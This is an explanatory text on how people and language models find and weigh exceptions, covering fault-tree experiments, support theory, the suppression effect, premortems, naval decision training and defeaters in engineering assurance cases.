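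### Fault trees with missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a last branch called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

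A group of 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Causes from a missing branch belong under "all other problems", so these two groups should have increased that branch by the amount the first group gave to the missing ones. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw one with branches missing.

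| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the missing branches | "Other" as they judged it | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

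In the first row, "other" should have risen by 39 points but rose by 6.2, or 16% of the missing probability. The students assigned the rest to the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The last column shows a larger difference, since the mechanics transferred about two and a half times as much of the missing probability as students who saw the same tree. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still transferred less than half of it.

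The "correct" figures in the table are other people's estimates rather than statistics about real cars, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth.

Researchers also disagree about why it happened. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests three explanations. *Availability* means people judge a cause to be rare if they can't easily bring it to mind. *Ambiguity* means the branches overlap, so someone who sees no ignition branch may count an ignition fault under the battery. *Credibility* means people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The original instructions may have encouraged such trust. They included a warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but they also described the listed ones as "major", so a student could reasonably infer that anything missing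 was minor.

Only the first explanation involves a failure to think of exceptions. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because in a second study people who saw a tree with missing branches also judged starting failures less likely overall, and moving faults from one branch to another would not have changed the total. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo found a similar effect among hospitality managers judging problems in their own industry, so it is not limited to students or cars.

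"All other problems" is like the leak probability in a Bayesian network, since one number covers every unlisted cause. An expert asked to estimate the leak probability will therefore probably set it too low if the list of named causes is short.

### Unpacking "all other causes"

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If someone compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A, the judged probability of H is

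s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s measures how much support the person finds for each description. Replacing a general description with a list of its cases, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, generally increases the support for it. If H consists of two separate cases, H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Suppose a driver whose car won't start finds support of 6 for a flat battery and 2 for "something else". The judged probability of a flat battery is 6/8, or 0.75. A passenger then asks about "a fuel problem, a faulty starter or something else", and the driver finds support of 2, 1 and 1 for these. The judged probability of a flat battery falls to 6/10, or 0.60, although neither of them has learned anything new about the car.

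Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found this effect among doctors in 1995. The doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain and assigned probabilities to her possible diagnoses. One group had two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. Another group had the same options plus three more named diagnoses. This group gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" did for the first group.

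People might take the longer list as a hint about which diagnoses are likely. To test this explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, using the last digit of the person's telephone number as the number. That digit gives no information about family size, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

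That result also shows that unpacking can overcorrect. When people judge several specific possibilities separately, the total tends to be too high, so a long list of exceptions may lead them to overestimate the chance of failure, just as a short one leads them to underestimate it. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. But the students in the fault-tree study were estimating frequencies, and the missing branches still had a large effect on their estimates.

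The choice of examples matters too. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into unusual cases can lower its judged probability, contrary to the inequality above. Naming rare diseases makes people think about those instead of the common ones. An engineer who lists only unusual ways for a bridge to fail could therefore leave readers more confident in the bridge than they would be without a list.

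### Exceptions to everyday rules

Researchers have also studied how thinking of exceptions affects the conclusions people draw. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that a student had an essay to write, and that if she had an essay to write, she would study late in the library. Nearly everyone (96%) concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that if the library stayed open, the student would study late there, only 38% drew this conclusion. Psychologists call this drop the *suppression effect*.

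In standard logic the conclusion still follows, because an extra premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. But people treated the first rule as having exceptions, as they do with "birds fly". Mentioning a possible exception was enough to change most people's answer, even though nobody had said that the library was closed. They may have taken the remark as a reminder of something they knew or as a hint that the library might be shut.

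Denise Cummins and colleagues removed the hint in the 1990s by not mentioning any exceptions. For each of several rules, one group of people first listed *disabling conditions*, which stop a cause from having its usual effect. "If you jump into a swimming pool, you get wet" has few, while "if you put fertilizer on plants, they grow quickly" has many. A second group then reasoned with the rules alone. They were less willing to draw the conclusion when the first group had listed many disabling conditions for the rule, so they must have been recalling some themselves.

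Psychologists at the University of Leuven then tested whether one such condition is enough to make people reject a conclusion, as an influential theory implied, or whether each additional one has an effect. They gave 86 students five rules, each with zero to four disabling conditions printed below it. The students rated how sure they were of each conclusion on an 11-point scale. Their ratings fell roughly in a straight line as the number of conditions rose.

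The Leuven group did not print any conditions in their second experiment. Twenty students had 90 seconds per rule to write down as many disabling conditions as they could, and 19 of them returned about a month later to reason with 16 of the rules. On average, the more conditions students had thought of for a rule, the less sure they were of a conclusion drawn from it. For the basic inference from cause to effect, 63% of the students showed a steady decline in confidence, none showed a single sharp drop, and the rest fitted neither pattern.

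This sensitivity is useful, but the number of exceptions is a poor guide to how often a rule will fail. A rule with four independent exceptions, each with a 1% chance of occurring, works about 96% of the time, while a rule with one exception that occurs 30% of the time works 70% of the time. The Leuven experiments measured how many exceptions people had in mind, but did not measure whether people weighted those exceptions by probability.

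Searching for exceptions also takes mental effort. *Working memory and counterexample retrieval for causal conditionals* (2005) reports that people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over short periods, think of more counterexamples in a limited time. Attending to one kind of exception may also make it harder to think of another. In the first Leuven experiment, students who saw disabling conditions became more willing to infer a cause from its effect, for instance fertilizer from quick growth. The psychologists suggest that processing the conditions left less capacity for thinking of other causes, such as plenty of sunlight.

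None of these psychologists used Laskey's four levels, so the placements in this table are an interpretation.

| Experiment | Where the exception came from | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne's library; the printed conditions at Leuven | The experimenter stated it | Explicit |
| The second Leuven experiment | People had thought of it a month earlier and had to retrieve it again | Implicit |
| Cummins's rules | People had to find it in their general knowledge without being asked | Background |
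| Fault trees with missing branches | People knew of the missing causes but did not see them listed | Background |

The second Leuven experiment fits the implicit level only loosely, because the students might have thought of the same conditions without the earlier session. None of the experiments tests embedded exceptions. Experimenters can check whether people retrieve exceptions they know, but no instructions can make participants retrieve an exception they have no concept of.

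### Arguing against oneself

The simplest remedy is to ask people why they might be wrong. In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely each chosen answer was to be correct. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In the second of two experiments, some participants wrote down a reason for their answer, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer made their confidence more accurate. Writing a supporting reason did not help, presumably because participants had already thought of one when choosing.

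Asking people for many reasons to doubt a conclusion can make them more confident in it. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who had to think of two. People found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. Someone who tries to list ten exceptions to a rule and gets stuck after four might likewise conclude that the rule is reliable.

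In 2017, Daniel Walters, Philip Fernbach, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman asked people to list what they did not know that would help them answer a question. For example, a person judging which of two cities has more inhabitants might write that they don't know how large either city's suburbs are. Making this list reduced overconfidence more than considering why the other answer might be right. It lowered confidence on topics where people were overconfident and did not change it where their confidence was accurate or too low.

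This prompt may be the most relevant to deeper exceptions, because it doesn't require people to think of the exception itself. A doctor can notice that nobody has asked about a patient's recent travel without thinking of a particular tropical disease. But the doctor must already know that travel matters, so the prompt helps with background exceptions and gives at most a general warning about embedded ones. The evidence is also limited to quiz questions, where the experimenters knew the answers, and doesn't cover plans or models.

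### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem*, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, is a meeting held before a project starts. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has been a disaster. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then goes through the reasons and strengthens the plan.

In a 2007 article, Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Mitchell and colleagues varied whether an event was set in the future or the past, and whether it was certain or merely possible. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations with a higher proportion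 of specific events, as opposed to general circumstances. Moving the event from the future to the past had little effect. If this carries over to teams, the useful part of a premortem is the instruction to treat failure as certain, rather than the instruction to imagine that it has already happened.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010, using a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing only the plan's drawbacks. This shows that people took their own objections seriously, but not that they ended up with the right level of confidence, since nobody carried out the plan.

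A premortem also makes people more willing to voice doubts. A junior engineer who doubts a plan may keep quiet in an ordinary meeting, but in a premortem the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed and to give reasons why. The engineer can then tell the team about an exception they had already noticed.

### Training naval officers

Marvin Cohen, whose earlier program revised doubtful assumptions when evidence conflicted, later worked on training people to do the same. Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf (1996) studied naval officers who have a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. They found that experienced officers first recognise a familiar pattern and then, if there is time, look for problems with that interpretation: missing information, conflicting evidence, and assumptions that might be wrong.

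The training teaches this as a procedure. An officer who thinks an aircraft is about to attack builds a story about what the pilot is trying to do and checks the evidence against it. If the aircraft is flying too slowly for an attack, the officer looks for an explanation, such as engine trouble. Each explanation adds an assumption, so the officer then has to ask whether the whole story is still plausible. In an exercise called the crystal ball, the instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be wrong and asks how that could be. When the officer gives an explanation, the instructor says the crystal ball has ruled it out and asks for another.

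Cohen and colleagues tested the training on simulated encounters. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence, and thought of more explanations for it and more alternative assessments. Their conclusions also tended to agree more with an expert's. This agreement is a better standard than a fall in confidence, but the expert could overlook the same things as the officers.

The officers also learn to question an assessment only while the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. This is a practical version of the expected value of refinement that they can apply without a calculation.

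### Recording defeaters in safety arguments

Some engineers search for exceptions systematically. They write an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe or has some other required property, and record possible defeaters in it. The method builds on *eliminative induction*, which Francis Bacon described in 1620. People using it become more confident in a claim as they eliminate reasons to doubt it.

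Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to a medical device with a keypad. (This Klein is Ari Klein, not the inventor of the premortem.) The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. Two pieces of evidence support it: a design review found no ambiguities, and logs of people using the keypad show no mistakes. The engineers then ask how each piece of evidence might fail:

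| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewed design is not the current one | Yes |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Yes |
| Usage logs | Someone recorded the logs inaccurately | Yes |
| Usage logs | There were too few trials | Yes |
| Usage logs | The users were not typical | No |
| Usage logs | The conditions of use were not typical | No |

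The result is 4|6, read as "four out of six". Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. They are mainly interested in the two remaining doubts, because the engineers can decide whether those are worth more work.

A count of eliminated doubts gives every doubt the same weight. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the count does not define how much eliminating a defeater should increase confidence. An engineer could turn 4|6 (four of six doubts eliminated) into 98|100 by adding 94 trivial doubts and eliminating them all, while the two serious doubts remained.

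*Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, keeps the defeaters but judges the case differently. Anyone with a doubt attaches it as a defeater to a particular step in the argument (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). Until someone investigates the doubt, the software marks that step, and every conclusion that depends on it, as unsupported. If the engineers sustain the defeater, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or explicitly accept the problem as a small residual risk. If they refute it, they can keep it in the file as commentary for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

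In their example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The defeater is that these three checks are not enough, because any of the parts might work now and fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has answered it for the switch or the wiring. The conclusion that the light is all right therefore remains unsupported, and the electrician has to add an argument that the parts will keep working.

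Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities only after the argument has passed this test. By default, the software adds up the doubts. If each of three parts has a 1% chance of being faulty and there is a 2% chance that the list of parts is incomplete, the total doubt is 5%. As with the twenty assumptions in the earlier example, the sum is the highest possible chance that something is wrong, counting only the doubts that someone has entered.

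### Language models as finders of defeaters

Engineers have started asking language models for defeaters, partly because people tend to overlook weaknesses in their own arguments. In an early test on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that models could produce both known defeaters and plausible new ones.

In a larger evaluation, reported in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters from a language model. About 52% gave concrete details of what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. About 5% were beyond repair, for reasons such as incoherence or irrelevance. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the system while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model, and about 23% came only from the practitioners. The practitioners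 found the model especially useful as a check after they had made a first attempt themselves.

Viger argues that using language models to suggest defeaters is relatively safe, because a made-up defeater causes needless doubt, not false confidence. That is true of a single suggestion, but reviewers who have to work through dozens of poor ones may become careless with the good ones, and a long list of dismissed suggestions can make a safety argument look better tested than it is. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) also raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. If so, engineers who leave the search to a model might understand their own system less well.

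It is also unclear what counts as a good defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) notes that two safety experts who reviewed LLM-generated defeaters in 2024 agreed only slightly about their quality, and proposes a program to score them more consistently. But a program can be consistently wrong, and without agreement among experts there is no obvious standard to check it against. The 32% adoption rate has the same problem, since other practitioners might have chosen differently.

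The evidence is disputed, and there is little of it. A NASA survey, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Six proposed using the models to generate defeaters, and only eight of the 14 described any test of whether their proposal worked. Viger's 171 defeaters date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are better treated as a minimum for current models. For example, two recent models solved every task in DeFAb, although those tasks have answers that a program can check. Nobody has yet shown how many real design flaws a current model would find that experienced reviewers had missed.

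### What a cleared list leaves out

An engineer who thinks of four of the six doubts about the keypad and eliminates all four scores 4|4, which counts as total confidence. A more thorough colleague who thinks of all six but eliminates only four scores 4|6. The less thorough engineer gets the better score because the score includes only the doubts each engineer listed.

The designers of these methods know that a list of exceptions may be incomplete. Goodenough and colleagues include a defeater for the possibility that the engineers have missed a relevant design error, and the electrician's argument has a separate claim that the three checks are the only ones needed. Like Laskey's catch-all rebuttal, these entries make the possibility of an unlisted exception explicit. But to rule out that possibility, someone has to judge that the list is complete, and the students and mechanics were bad at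 judging this with fault trees.

Assurance 2.0 aims for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a more realistic standard, that reviewers cannot imagine any such information. This test misses embedded exceptions because nobody can imagine them. The software also treats each step as sound until someone objects, so it cannot distinguish a step that survived a long search for objections from one that nobody examined.

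People who underestimate unlisted causes will be too confident after ruling out the listed ones. Suppose a braking system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Causes on the engineers' list account for 6 percentage points and unlisted causes for 4, and at most one flaw is present. If the engineers rule out every listed cause, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If they had allowed only 1 point for unlisted causes, much as people do with missing branches, they would estimate the chance at about 1%.

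A search that finds nothing can still provide evidence about what is missing. If a second team finds nothing using a method that would detect half of the unlisted flaws, the chance of a flaw falls from about 4% to about 2%. To calculate this, a reviewer needs to know how the team searched as well as what it found. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording this in *Defeater Cards*. After reviewing 46 papers, they list 16 things that engineers should document, including who raised a defeater, what method they used, why anyone dismissed it, and what would justify reconsidering it. They warn that without such records, people can manipulate an audit to project false confidence. They have tried the form on two systems but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

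Comparing two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. In Viger's study, 23 of every 100 defeaters came only from people and 30 only from the model. If the other 47 came from both, the model found 47 of the people's 70, or 67%. If it also found 67% of the defeaters that people missed, the 30 it found would be out of about 45, so both searches would have missed about 15 for every 100 found. This assumes that the model and the people searched independently and that every defeater was equally easy to find. A model that has learned from engineers' writing probably misses some of the same defeaters as they do, so the real number is likely to be higher.

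Even this estimate covers only exceptions that at least one searcher could have found. Slovic and colleagues mention the insecticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it controversial. Two independent teams of experts could have searched for those side effects at the time, agreed completely, and estimated that they had missed nothing.
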